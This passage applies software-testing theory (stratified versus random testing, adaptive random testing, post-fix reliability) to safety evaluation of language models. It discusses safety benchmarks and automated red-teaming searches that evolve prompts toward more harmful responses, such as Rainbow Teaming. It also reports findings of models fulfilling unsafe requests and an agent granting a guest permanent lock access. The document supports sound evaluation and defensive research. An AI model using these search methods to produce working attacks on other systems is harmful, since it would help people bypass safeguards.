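They got much larger differences by lowering the background rate and making some classes "hidden", so that random inputs practically never reached them. Their results match a program with 20 hidden classes and five exposed ones, one test in each, and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 in the exposed classes. Random testing then has a detection probability of 25 × 0.00001 = 0.00025, whatever happens in the hidden classes. Stratified testing depends heavily on them:

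| Failure rate in each hidden class | Detection probability, stratified |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0020 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00025 (break-even) |
| 0.000001 | 0.000070 |
| 0 | 0.000050 |

Stratified and random testing do equally well when the hidden classes fail exactly as often as the program as a whole, as the covariance condition requires. If the hidden classes fail more often than that, stratifying can be thousands of times better. If they fail less often, it can be worse by at most a factor of five, because five of the 25 tests still go to the exposed classes. Those five tests serve the same purpose as the proportional tests in a mixed allocation. Adding more hidden classes made stratified testing worse when those classes failed less often than average.

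If random inputs resemble real use, a failure they almost never reach will also harm few users. Despite such favourable odds, searching hidden classes for it is therefore worthwhile mainly when a single occurrence would be disastrous. Hamlet and Taylor made this exception for catastrophic failures.

They also tested how likely a hidden class must be to fail on every input for stratified testing to beat random testing. The experiment had 24 hidden classes and one exposed class, which they adjusted to hold the overall failure rate constant. A few hidden classes, picked at random, failed on every input. Over 100 trials at low overall failure rates, stratified testing was clearly better when each hidden class had at least a 1 in 100 chance of being one of these. When the chance was 1 in 1,000, random testing was significantly better.

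At these chances, with 24 hidden classes, a class that always fails appears in about one program in five in the first case and about one in 42 in the second. In most trials of the second kind, stratified testing therefore used nearly all its tests on classes with little to find. The verdict in favour of random testing probably describes those typical trials rather than the average across all trials. With one test per class, stratified testing would be certain to detect a failure in 1 in 42 programs, and that alone would exceed random testing's average detection probability whenever the overall failure rate was below about 1 in 1,000. A tester can reasonably accept doing worse most of the time for the sake of a rare but valuable find, so it matters whether a comparison measures typical or average performance.

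In another run, Hamlet and Taylor tested the effect of homogeneity, which testers had traditionally wanted from their classes. They let the failure rates of the bad hidden classes range from 0.2 to 1 instead of from 0.9 to 1. This made stratified testing at most 22% less effective, and it had no effect when bad classes were very rare.

Hamlet and Taylor concluded that the advantage of partition testing comes only from extra sampling in regions where failures can occur. This is slightly too strong, since proportional allocation gains a little without any extra sampling. A few classes that fail far more often than average help the tester more than many nearly homogeneous classes with ordinary failure rates. Duran and Ntafos had assumed the opposite, as had most designers of coverage methods, which aim to exercise every feature of a program regardless of where it is likely to fail.

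### Suspicion testing

If the gain comes from knowing where failures are likely, testers should collect that knowledge deliberately. Hamlet and Taylor proposed a method for this and called it "suspicion testing". They listed signs that a routine, a self-contained piece of a program, may cause trouble:

- The least experienced programmer on the project wrote it.
- It has a history of failure, in development or in use.
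- It failed an inspection, and programmers had to change it substantially late in the design.
- It was part of a design change that began after most of the coding was complete.
- A designer or programmer feels uneasy about it.

Testers still run every routine, but they run more tests on the suspect ones. For example, if a routine would normally need N random tests to exercise all its branches, a suspect routine might get 5N. Like a mixed allocation, this design leaves no part of the program untested, but it lacks the same guarantee because it has no proportional share.

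Chen and colleagues were less hopeful about such knowledge. Their analysis assumes no information about the failures, mainly because testers can seldom get accurate enough information before testing starts. Their caution makes sense for a new program, but the company has complaints about the previous version of its model and a record of which topics its engineers retrained. These are the closest equivalents to a routine's history of failure and late changes, and they are easy to consult.

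Oversampling a stratum also stops helping once the faults suspected there have been found and fixed. Hamlet and Taylor observed that once programmers have corrected all the faults of the kind a partition was meant to expose, the tests that exposed them have no further significance. If the company fixes the medicines advice but keeps its quotas, it goes on oversampling a stratum that now fails less often than average, and the covariance turns negative. A few tests should stay there to check that the fault doesn't come back, but the rest would be more useful in other strata.

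### Safety suites with fixed quotas

Public safety suites often use equal quotas, for reasons largely unrelated to where failures are suspected. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted the prompts of ten earlier datasets into 44 categories of potentially unsafe request and found them badly unbalanced. Fraud, for example, had nearly three times as many prompts as self-harm. They argued that failures in the neglected categories can be just as severe, and they wrote new prompts until every category had ten, 440 in all. Fine categories also let users exclude topics they consider acceptable, such as legal advice. A further 8,800 prompts rephrase the same requests in 20 ways, including slang, persuasion and other languages.

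According to the dataset card (SORRY-Bench, 2025), the March 2025 release was also meant to capture all categories equally, with ten prompts in each of 44 categories. The developers dropped the "Impersonation" category because its definition was ambiguous and most models more or less fulfilled the requests.

The AILuminate benchmark has a similar design on a larger scale. It comes from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and universities. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 hazard categories, from violent crimes to specialised advice on health, law, money and elections. The benchmark has two sets of 12,000 prompts, a practice set for developers and a confidential set for official grades, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. MLCommons required its suppliers to spread the prompts evenly over the hazards and over two kinds of user, one naive and one with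 a basic understanding of AI safety measures. MLCommons now lists 24,000 prompts per language in the same 12 categories.

Ghosh and colleagues don't defend the even split as such, but it suits the grades they want to give. Each system gets a grade for every hazard as well as an overall one, because different products face different hazards and developers need to see where a system is weak. A hazard with only a handful of prompts could not support a grade of its own. (The overall grade pools all the responses, so it depends on the quotas too.)

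Equal numbers per category do not make a suite neutral, because somebody has to decide what counts as a category. Self-harm is one of 44 categories in SORRY-Bench and, together with suicide, one of 12 in AILuminate. The number of prompts per category also limits what a suite can find. If the prompts were a random draw from their category, the figures would be:

| | SORRY-Bench, base prompts | AILuminate, official set |
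|---|---|---|
| Categories | 44 | 12 |
| Prompts per category | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share of prompts about self-harm | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| Chance of missing a 1-in-100 failure within a category | 0.90 | 0.00004 |
| Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure within a category | 0.99 | 0.37 |

In SORRY-Bench, the categories differed enough for the allocation to matter. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models and measured how often each fulfilled an unsafe request. On average, the models fulfilled only 9% to 11% of requests concerning harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, but at least half of the requests in eight of the 44 categories. Most models readily gave legal advice. Many earlier datasets had left this category out, so including it raised the expected number of failures, if such advice counts as a failure.

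The same results show how a suspicion based on other models can backfire. Gemini-1.5-Flash, a Google model, refused every request in all five advice categories, including legal advice. A tester who had moved prompts into those categories because other models failed there would have found nothing. Results from a model's earlier versions can also mislead. Most earlier versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused most requests for advice on adult topics, while GPT-4o fulfilled most of them, in line with a policy OpenAI had published. These are older models, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *SORRY-Bench*, an entry in a database of AI tests, marks the suite as saturated, which usually means that a test no longer separates the best models.

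The rate of unacceptable responses varies less across AILuminate's hazard categories. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) ran 1,200 AILuminate prompts, 100 per hazard, on 39 models with published weights. Without any jailbreak (a prompt crafted to get round a model's safeguards), the share of unacceptable responses ranged from 11% for hate to 41% for sexual content and averaged 20%.

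Nobody has published how often users make each kind of harmful request, so the shares p_i are unknown. Whatever they are, these figures imply that the failure rate for a random sample of such requests must lie between 11% and 41%. Equal quotas, with a rate of 20%, therefore find between half and 1.8 times as many failures as random sampling from the same 12 hazards. With failure rates this high, either method would find plenty of examples within a hundred prompts.

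Part of the spread may come from the judge, a language model that wrongly flagged 30% of acceptable responses in a trial and missed 17% of unacceptable ones. That trial used prompts altered by jailbreaks, and the error rates must differ on plain prompts, since a judge that wrongly flagged 30% of acceptable responses could hardly report only 11% for hate. The order of the hazards isn't stable either. On its results site, MLCommons publishes grade boundaries at fixed multiples of a reference system's rate of unacceptable responses. These boundaries imply that the reference system's rates are about 24% for sexual content, 22% for violent crimes and 15% for suicide and self-harm. In Goel and colleagues' results, suicide and self-harm had a slightly higher rate than violent crimes, at 26% against 25%.

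How the prompts are divided among hazards matters much less than the decision to use only prompts meant to provoke harm. Both suites oversample harmful requests enormously compared with the company's log, and neither includes any ordinary prompts. When testing whether a model will help with a crime, the covariance is strongly positive. For harm that arises when someone asks for help with medication notes, the oversampling ratio is zero, so adding more prompts per hazard won't reveal it. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't use prompts from real users, which they considered almost impossible because of privacy and the nature of the prompts.

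AILuminate would be a poor way to find the company's failure, even in the medicines stratum. Its health prompts fall under specialised advice. Under that category's instructions, judges check whether a response contains advice and a disclaimer, but do not assess its accuracy. A wrong answer about two medicines will usually pass if it ends by suggesting that the user ask a doctor.

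## What makes a good stratum

Oversampling helps only if the model fails much more often on some strata than on others. Testers therefore have to define strata in which harmful behaviour is concentrated before they know where it occurs.

### Homogeneous strata and concentrated ones

A stratum is homogeneous if all its inputs fail or none do. It is concentrated if its failure rate is far above the average, even though most of its inputs may pass. The company's log shows the difference. Suppose the dangerous advice comes from 100 medicines prompts that fail every time:

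| Stratum | Homogeneous? | Concentrated? | Tests for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 failing prompts | Yes | Yes, 10,000 times the average rate | 1 |
| All 10,000 medicines prompts | No | Yes, 100 times the average rate | 299 |
| Writing and editing | Yes, because nothing fails | No | No number is enough |
| A random tenth of the log | No | No | About 30,000 |

Homogeneity helps find failures only in a stratum that fails, like the one in the first row, and testers can't expect to define such a stratum. Hamlet and Taylor explained why with a theorem about ordinary programs. Suppose two inputs share a class only if the program gives them the same output and the specification requires the same output for both. Every class is then homogeneous, because the actual output matches the required one either for all its members or for none. So if one test from every class passes,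 the program is correct.

It is hard to know which classes exist. If the program that names triangles answers "equilateral" for three equal sides, it may still give the same answer for some isosceles triangle. To be sure of having tested every class, the tester must first show that no such isosceles triangle exists, which amounts to proving the program correct without running it. If the classes are imperfect, a large one may still mix good and bad inputs, and the tester must still choose which of its inputs to try. Anyone can draw a perfect partition around a fault they have already found, which Hamlet and Taylor compared to shooting an arrow and then painting the target around it.

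Likewise, if the company could sort its prompts exactly into those that get dangerous advice and those that don't, it could block the first group and cancel the tests. It can realistically hope for the second row, a stratum that it can recognise from the prompts alone and whose prompts get dangerous advice far more often than average.

### Not knowing which stratum is bad

Testers often expect some stratum to fail badly but don't know which one. *Partition testing vs. random testing* (Gutjahr, 1999) showed that this uncertainty favours stratifying. Earlier analyses treated each stratum's failure rate as a fixed number, and when those rates are all equal, stratified and random testing are equally likely to find a failure. Gutjahr treated the rates as random variables, which can represent a tester's beliefs before testing. If the rates are independent and have the same expected value, equal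 fixed rates are the worst case for stratified testing, which can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure, where k is the number of strata.

Suppose the company divides its log into medicines prompts (1%) and everything else (99%), and can run only two tests. If the model fails on exactly one prompt in ten in each stratum, stratified and random sampling both find a failure with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

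Now suppose each stratum has a 0.1 chance of being bad, meaning that every prompt in it produces a failure, and otherwise produces none. The expected failure rate is still 0.1 in both. A tester who runs one test in each stratum finds a failure unless both are sound, so the detection probability stays at 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Two random tests nearly always land in the large stratum, where the second adds no information. If the large stratum is bad, which has probability 0.1, random testing almost certainly finds a failure. If only the medicines stratum is bad, which has probability 0.09, random testing finds a failure with probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.02. The total detection probability is 0.102, so stratifying is 1.9 times as likely to find a failure, close to Gutjahr's limit of two.

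This is compatible with Chen and Yu's proof that only proportional allocation is safe for every program, because their guarantee holds even for the worst possible placement of the failures, while Gutjahr averages over all the placements the tester considers possible.

When failures are rare the advantage shrinks, and it depends more on the premise of equal expectations. Give the company 10,000 tests again, and suppose the rest of the log has a 10% chance of containing a fault that shows on one prompt in 10,000. The medicines stratum may contain a similar fault, with a chance that varies:

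| Chance of a fault in the medicines stratum | Detection probability, 5,000 tests in each stratum | Detection probability, random testing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (equal expectations) | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| 6.4% (break-even) | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 0% | 0.039 | 0.063 |

In this example, stratifying therefore remains the better choice unless the premise is wrong by more than about a third. The premise is cautious for a small stratum that testers defined around a particular concern, since they expect a higher failure rate there than elsewhere. But it is too generous for a topic on which developers have trained the model heavily for safety.

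The independence of failure rates across strata is also doubtful, because one round of safety training affects a model's behaviour on many topics at once. If the rates in all strata always rose and fell together, they would be equal and the two methods would perform equally well. Gutjahr also analysed a model with dependent failure rates, and stratified testing still performed consistently better.

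### Points, strips and blocks

Whether a tester can draw concentrated strata depends on how the failing inputs are distributed, which researchers have studied in programs that process numbers. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) describes a study of control software for nuclear reactors in which virtually every fault caused failures in one unbroken region of the input space. It also describes three failure patterns that F. T. Chan and colleagues named in 1996. In a block pattern, the failing inputs form one or a few compact regions. In a strip pattern, they form a long, narrow band, and in a point pattern they are scattered singly or in tiny groups. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier studies found strips and blocks more often than points.

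*Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) gives an example in which the failing inputs form a strip. A program reads two numbers between 0 and 10 and should check whether their sum is greater than 4, but the programmer has typed 3. The program fails when the sum is above 3 and at most 4, a diagonal strip covering 3.5% of the possible inputs. A tester who has already tried 2.2 and 2.2 without a failure learns little by trying 2.1 and 2.1.

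Adaptive random testing uses this idea to spread tests apart without naming any strata. The version that Chen, Leung and Mak tried works as follows:

1. Run one random input.
2. Draw ten random candidates for the next test.
3. For each candidate, measure the distance to the nearest input already run.
4. Run the candidate with the largest such distance, discard the others and return to step 2.

In one experiment, 12 published numerical programs with planted errors failed on between 3 and 18 inputs in 10,000. The average number of tests needed to reach the first failure fell from 1,431 to 686 (52%) in the best case and from 636 to 629 (about 1%) in the worst. It fell by at least 34% for nine of the 12 programs.

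A saving of about half is also the most such a method can achieve. Chen and Merkel (2008), in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, studied a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of the failing region but not its location. Suppose one input in 1,000 fails and the failing inputs form a single block. The tester can lay out about 1,000 tests in a grid so that one must hit the block. On average, the hit comes after about 500 tests, while random testing needs 1,000. To save more than half, the tester needs some information about where the failures are.

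### The dispute over adaptive random testing

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, argued that even these savings were mostly an illusion, because earlier studies had used programs with unreasonably high failure rates and had ignored the time spent calculating distances. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 deliberately altered programs. One, a version of the triangle program, failed on about 1.5 inputs in 100,000. According to Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2025), in *Adaptive Random Testing with Qgrams*, the two methods needed about the same number of tests to find that fault (the difference was not statistically significant). Random testing took 10.3 milliseconds on average, and adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes.

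The method is slow because it compares every candidate with every earlier test, so doubling the number of tests quadruples the number of comparisons. Even if spreading the tests halved the number needed, to about 33,000, the tester would calculate 5.5 billion distances. Arcuri and Briand worked out that the method would save time at this failure rate only if running one test took 165,000 times as long as calculating one distance.

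Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, replied that he would not believe conclusions from injected faults without evidence that they hold for real faults. His objection applies equally to the 12 programs behind the early savings.

Biagiola and colleagues removed most of the computation needed to choose varied tests. Their method keeps running counts of the short character sequences in all previous tests and picks the candidate that would make these counts most varied, so each candidate needs only one calculation, however many tests came before. On six web applications, it reached on average four times as many unique coverage targets as random testing. In a simulation with rare faults, it needed about a tenth as many tests. This saving far exceeds Chen and Merkel's limit, so the method must have done more than spread the tests. Its preference for varied strings presumably also steered it towards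 those on which the altered program failed.

For language models, the time spent computing distances matters much less. A model takes seconds to answer a prompt, while a computer can compare two embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) in about a microsecond. The ratio of these times is around a million, well above Arcuri and Briand's threshold. Choosing 10,000 prompts by the four steps above would take the company about 500 million comparisons, or eight minutes of computing.

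The harder problem is finding a suitable distance. Chen, Kuo and colleagues say that it should estimate how likely two inputs are to fail together. Closeness in meaning may be a poor estimate, because jailbreaks exploit cases where the model refuses one request but answers another with the same meaning. For inputs that aren't numbers, Chen, Kuo and colleagues suggest listing the features that affect a program's behaviour and counting how many differ between two inputs. The tester still has to decide which features matter, as when stratifying.

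### Six ways to sort prompts

Testers can sort a language model's inputs by at least six features. A feature is useful for defining strata only if testers can see it before the model answers.

| Strata by | Can the tester sort an input before running it? | Do failure rates differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard topic | Usually, from the wording | Yes, slightly in some tests and several-fold in others |
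| Language | Yes, unless the prompt mixes languages | Practitioners give examples |
| User intent | Only if the purpose is known or clear | Yes, but the order changes between applications |
| Conversation length | Only if the tester fixes the number of turns | Practitioners give examples |
| Tool use | By the tools on offer, not those the agent will choose | Yes, moderately |
| Embedding cluster | Yes, automatically | Depends on the embedding |

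Safety suites usually stratify by hazard topic. Failure rates differed widely between categories in SORRY-Bench, but *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller spread. When a language model wrote and refined attacks on five open models, about 20% of attacks aimed at psychological harm succeeded, compared with 18% of those aimed at people's autonomy and 13% of those aimed at physical harm. A tester who aimed every attack at psychological harm would find only about a sixth more failures than one who split the attacks evenly. These three strata are much too broad to concentrate the failures.

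The best evidence on user intent and tool use concerns agents that carry out tasks by calling functions in other software. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a framework since renamed TAI3, tested agents on ordinary requests with no attacker involved. Some requests were valid, some were invalid and should have been rejected, and some lacked information that the agent should have asked for. The researchers made five attempts per stratum to find a request that the agent would mishandle.

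When the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, they found an error in 55% to 74% of the strata, depending on the application and the type of request. Invalid requests were worst in finance, valid ones in smart-home control and incomplete ones in office work. A tester who oversampled invalid requests because of the finance results would have picked the least error-prone type in the office tools. (These percentages count strata in which a determined search succeeded, so they are much higher than the failure rate users would see.)

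The evidence on language and conversation length is thinner. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or use red-teaming datasets. One had asked a model in English and Chinese whether using a phone for a long time harms the eyes. The model gave a sarcastic warning of blindness in English and told the user to stop worrying in Chinese. Another interviewee said that a model that is safe in each of several languages can fail on sentences that mix them. Others said that a model may refuse a request in the first turn and comply later in the conversation, yet 19 of the 22 worked only with single prompts. These are examples rather than measurements, but they justify some tests in each stratum.

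Embedding clusters need no list of topics, since a program can group similar prompts by itself. They can reveal groups that nobody thought to name, and they also expose duplicates. One interviewee complained that BeaverTails, a popular dataset, labels more than 100 harmful actions but that most entries merely reword the same ones. Whether the clusters also separate high failure rates from low ones has to be checked for each model. (Strata based on a surrogate model's uncertainty are mainly a tool for measuring failure rates.)

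### Strata from an agent's functions

Testers can define strata more systematically for agents, because the functions that agents call have formal descriptions. Feng and colleagues built their strata from 80 functions with 233 parameters, the values that an agent has to fill in. They divided the possible values of each parameter into classes that the agent should treat alike, and made each class a cell to test. For a month parameter, for example, the numbers 1 to 12 are valid, 13 is invalid, and "last month" depends on the date of the request.

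For each cell, a language model wrote a simple everyday request and reworded it in several ways that kept its meaning. A small model then predicted which versions the agent was most likely to misunderstand. The agent was tested only on those versions, because each of its actions can take 5 to 26 seconds. In one failure, a user asked for a guest to have weekly access through a smart lock. The lock doesn't support weekly access, but the agent granted the guest permanent access.

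The search found errors in 0.7 to 19.5 percentage points more of the cells than a simpler method that only reflected on its previous attempts. But both methods searched the same cells, so the gain came from better wording and ranking. The experiment didn't compare these strata with unstratified sampling.

The cells show how unevenly hand-built test sets cover an agent's work. In an existing benchmark, 60 test cases for an email function fell into only 4 of its 35 cells. For one web-search function, 100 test cases fell into only one of its six cells.

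These cells overlap, so strictly speaking they aren't strata. A request to let in a guest specifies who, when and for how long, so it belongs to one cell for each of those parameters. Hamlet and Taylor warned that their results don't cover overlapping groups. They described how to turn such groups into a true partition by treating every combination as a separate class. The number of combinations grows quickly. The smart-lock function's 19 cells, spread across four parameters, could make as many as 500.

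Statisticians usually cope with this through experimental design, which chooses a small, balanced set of combinations in place of all of them. Suppose a tester distinguishes three topics, three languages, three conversation lengths and three sets of tools. There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, but a design called an orthogonal array needs only nine to include every pair of values once, such as every topic in every language. Nair and colleagues, in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, used experimental design to generate partitions and demonstrated them on a real application.

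Testing the nine combinations will expose a failure that depends on one feature or on two together, provided it happens often enough in the affected prompts. If a failure needs a particular topic, language and length together, there is only a one-in-three chance that the nine include that combination. To keep the guarantees of a partition, the tester also needs some tests from the other 72 combinations, which the proportional part of a mixed allocation can supply.

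### Searching a grid for the worst prompt in each cell

Automated red-teaming often uses a grid of cells too. Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 20 treated red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of prompts, and judged a search by its success rate and how much of the space it covered. A search optimized only for success rate tends to find one weakness and keep producing variations of it.

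Quality-diversity search prevents this by comparing prompts only with others in the same cell. Samvelyan and colleagues brought it to red-teaming in 2024 with Rainbow Teaming, which uses a grid with risk type on one axis and attack style on the other. The program picks a prompt from the grid, has a language model rewrite it to suit another cell, and sends the result to the model under test. A judge compares the response with the one produced by that cell's current prompt, and the program keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful response. Over many rounds, the cells fill with increasingly strong attacks.

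Later versions kept the grid but changed the search method. Ruby Teaming (2024) added a memory of earlier attempts, and RainbowPlus (2025) lets a cell hold several prompts. Feng and colleagues use a similar memory for their agent tests, storing the kinds of rewording that caused errors and reusing them on other functions.

These searches treat all cells equally and search heavily within each one. This works well for finding examples of failures, and it makes failures that are rare within a cell easier to find than random draws would. However, the share of cells with a successful attack is not an estimate of the failure rate, because the search discards prompts that didn't work. An empty cell is also weak evidence of safety, since the rewriting model may have been bad at that type of attack.

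### Gaps in the list of categories

Any method that starts from a list of categories won't test for failures outside that list. Strata are supposed to cover the whole input space, but a taxonomy of harms covers only what its makers thought of as harmful.

The interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues show how such gaps arise and persist. People who reused a dataset generally adopted its definitions of harm and seldom questioned them. One considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category of a published taxonomy, but that follows only if the taxonomy is complete. Another chose mostly prompts about illegal activity because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. A team building a dataset about stigmas kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States.

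The obvious fix is to add a stratum for inputs that fit no other category. In the company's case, it would include the requests to shorten a relative's medication notes. This stratum is usually the largest and has no common theme to guide a search, so the tester has to sample from it at random.

Testers can also derive categories from the data. One interviewee fixed 22 categories before starting, while another collected real attempts to manipulate a chatbot and sorted them into six types. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues observe that the first approach can overlook unexpected harms and that the second relies more on the researcher's judgement. The two work well in sequence, because failures found in the leftover stratum can become new categories in the next round of testing.

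### Categories that steer red-teamers

Categories also affect the search when red-teamers receive them as instructions. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from "make the AI behave badly" to a single risk with its own list of subcategories. They then tested how the instructions affect results.

The study used five real sets of instructions, including ones from Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. For example, the broadest version might name physical harm, the middle version loss of life, and the narrowest version a specific way of causing death. The same attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

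Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the broadest instructions, 16.1% with the middle level and 17.3% with the narrowest. The differences were larger for some combinations of model and harm. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% when the instructions named something more specific. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggers refusals. For psychological harm, the narrowest instructions worked best. A finer stratum can therefore produce fewer failures because of how the tester asked, even if the model is no safer there.

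Instructions with examples did better than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), and instructions that defined harm did worse than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). These two comparisons are less reliable because there were only five sets of instructions, and the examples and definitions appeared only in particular sets. The main patterns also appeared when a leading commercial model was the attacker or target.

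Switching to another kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and switching to another target model changed them by 1.31. From a success rate of 17%, increases of that size would give about 20% and 21% respectively, so the choice of stratum mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. The study measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different harms they uncovered. Its attackers were language models, and human red-teamers may respond differently.

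When red-teamers find little in a stratum, the model may be safe there, or the instructions may have led them to the wrong prompts. To find out which, a team can give some members only the broad instruction and sort what they find into the same strata. If these members break the model in a stratum where those with detailed instructions failed, the detailed instructions were the problem.

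## Random from which distribution

"We sampled at random" is an incomplete description of a test, because the failure rate θ depends on the input distribution as well as the model, and so do the shares p_i used in proportional allocation. The company can draw its tests from a log of real prompts, but many red-teamers have no log and must draw from something else.

### Four distributions, four failure rates

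Suppose again that the model gives dangerous advice in response to one in 100 of users' prompts about combining medicines, and to no other prompts. The first row below is the company's log. The other three are invented, though each imitates a common practice.

| Where the tests come from | Share about combining medicines | Failure rate within that share | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day's real prompts | 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
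| A collection with 20 equal categories | 5% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Health questions written by a language model | 30% | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| An attacker repeating a prompt that always works | 100% | 1 in 1 | 1 in 1 |

A uniform draw from a prompt collection gives each entry the same chance, so the mix of prompts reflects the compilers' choices. A request that appears in 25 wordings is 25 times as likely to be drawn as one that appears once. The resulting failure rate can still help to compare two models on the same prompts, but it doesn't predict how often users will meet the failure.

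A language model can write thousands of prompts for a stratum that the log barely covers, but how often each kind of prompt comes up depends on the model's habits and instructions. The model may also write prompts that are too complete to cause the failure, which occurs when prompts omit details or only half-explain a situation. This is why the failure rate among the third row's medicines prompts is so low.

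An attacker doesn't draw prompts from a fixed distribution. Each attempt depends on the model's last answer, and once a prompt works, the attacker can keep using it.

### For and against real use

The main argument for sampling from the deployment distribution is that testers find failures in proportion to how often users meet them. A failure that affects 100 people a day is 100 times as likely to turn up in one random test as a failure that affects one person a day. Testers also don't need a theory about where the model is weak.

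One objection is that nobody knows the distribution. Frankl and colleagues conceded that assigning a probability to every input is usually far too much to ask, and that even a crude approximation takes considerable effort. A company with a log mostly avoids this problem because it can sample from the log without assigning any probabilities, but a company launching its first product has no log.

The way people use a model also changes after its release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, list new applications, world events, new tools and seasonal habits among the causes. They tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT over several releases. For the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain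 part of this. They now think a sample of the most recent conversations would have been better than one from the long period they used.

Failure rates also differ between users. If a hospital buys the company's assistant and 30% of its staff's prompts concern combining medicines, the staff face a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, thirty times the average for the whole log. If the company has estimated a failure rate for each stratum, it can estimate the hospital's rate by weighting them by the hospital's own mix of topics, provided that the staff's questions within each topic resemble everyone else's.

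### Reliability after the fixes

Detection probability is the chance that testing reveals at least one failure, however few users that failure affects. Frankl and colleagues instead judged testing methods by how often the program would still fail in use, assuming engineers fixed every failure the tests revealed.

Their model divides the failing inputs into failure regions, each removed by a single fix. They avoided the word "fault" because two programmers may repair the same failure with different changes, so a program has no definite number of faults. The model assumes that regions don't overlap, that testers notice every failure, and that a fix removes one whole region without causing new failures.

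Take a program with one region. An input from real use falls in it with probability q, and a targeted test falls in it with probability d, the detection rate. (This q is a failure rate, unlike the test shares q_i in the covariance condition.) The region survives T tests only if all of them miss it, so the expected failure rate after testing and fixing is:

random tests from real use: q(1 − q)^T

targeted tests: q(1 − d)^T

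Targeted testing therefore produces the more reliable program exactly when d > q. For the medicines failure, q is 0.0001 and the equal quotas over 20 strata described earlier give d = 0.0005, so testing with those quotas produces the more reliable program.

Targeted tests may cost more, however. If the budget buys T_D targeted tests or T_R random ones, targeted testing wins when (1 − d)^T_D is smaller than (1 − q)^T_R. For small d and q, taking logarithms turns this into

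d·T_D > q·T_R

Suppose experts have to write the prompts for the quotas, and 1,000 of their prompts cost as much as 10,000 from the log. Then d·T_D is 0.5 and q·T_R is 1, so random testing is the better choice, even though each random test is only a fifth as likely to show the failure.

### Finding more failures and fixing less

With several regions, the expected failure rate after the fixes is Σ q_i(1 − d_i)^T for T targeted tests drawn from a single distribution, where q_i is region i's failure rate in use and d_i is its detection rate. A method that finds more failures can then leave the program less reliable than a method that finds fewer.

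Frankl and colleagues built such a case from two strata, and the company's log can supply the numbers. Suppose 100 prompts a day ask about eating wild mushrooms, and one of them gets a dangerous answer. Another 100 dangerous answers are scattered over the other 999,900 prompts, all with the same cause, so one fix would remove them all. Because the company is worried about mushrooms, it uses 5,000 of its 10,000 tests on mushroom prompts.

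| | Random tests from real use | Half the tests on mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures shown, before any fix | 1 | 50 |
| Chance of showing at least one failure | 0.64 | Almost 1 |
| Chance of fixing the mushroom failure | 0.01 | Almost 1 |
| Chance of fixing the common failure | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Average dangerous answers a day after fixes (101 before) | 38 | 61 |

The targeted tests produce 50 times as many failures, but nearly all of them lead to the same fix, which protects one user a day. The common failure gets half as many tests as it would under random sampling. Frankl and colleagues called the extreme case the "debugger's nightmare", in which debugging appears to succeed but doesn't help users.

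Which method does better also depends on what the tester wants to guarantee. In another of their examples, a program has one large region with a failure rate of 0.01 and five small ones with 0.001 each. The goal is to bring the total rate down to 0.01 or less, using six tests. The targeted tester knows roughly where the small regions are and has an even chance of hitting each, but has only one test near the large region. They find at least one failure with probability 0.97, compared with 0.09 for random testing. However, their probability of reaching the goal is only 0.04, compared with 0.06 for the random tester, because the goal requires fixing either the large region or all five small ones. On average, the targeted tester still leaves a slightly lower failure rate, 0.0124 compared with 0.0144.

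Frankl and colleagues also found cases where random testing is more likely to show a failure but targeted testing leaves the better program. These cases needed careful tuning, and targeted testing's advantage was small. In one, targeted testing was ahead after 400 tests, but random testing had caught up by about 1,300 and was far ahead by 10,000. Targeted testing had fixed the largest region early but had almost no chance of finding the other 19.

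### Tests that have already led to a fix

Once the company has fixed the mushroom answers, all 5,000 mushroom tests pass. They would pass whether or not the common failure was still there. This shows that the fix worked on those prompts, but it gives little evidence about the rest of the system, because nobody chose the prompts to represent it.

Even the evidence about the fix is weaker for language models. Frankl and colleagues noted that a tester who sees a failure in one stratum may repair only the part of the failure region inside that stratum. Likewise, a model trained on the failing prompts may learn to handle their wording but still fail when a user rephrases the question. Further training can also cause new failures elsewhere, which Frankl and colleagues' model rules out.

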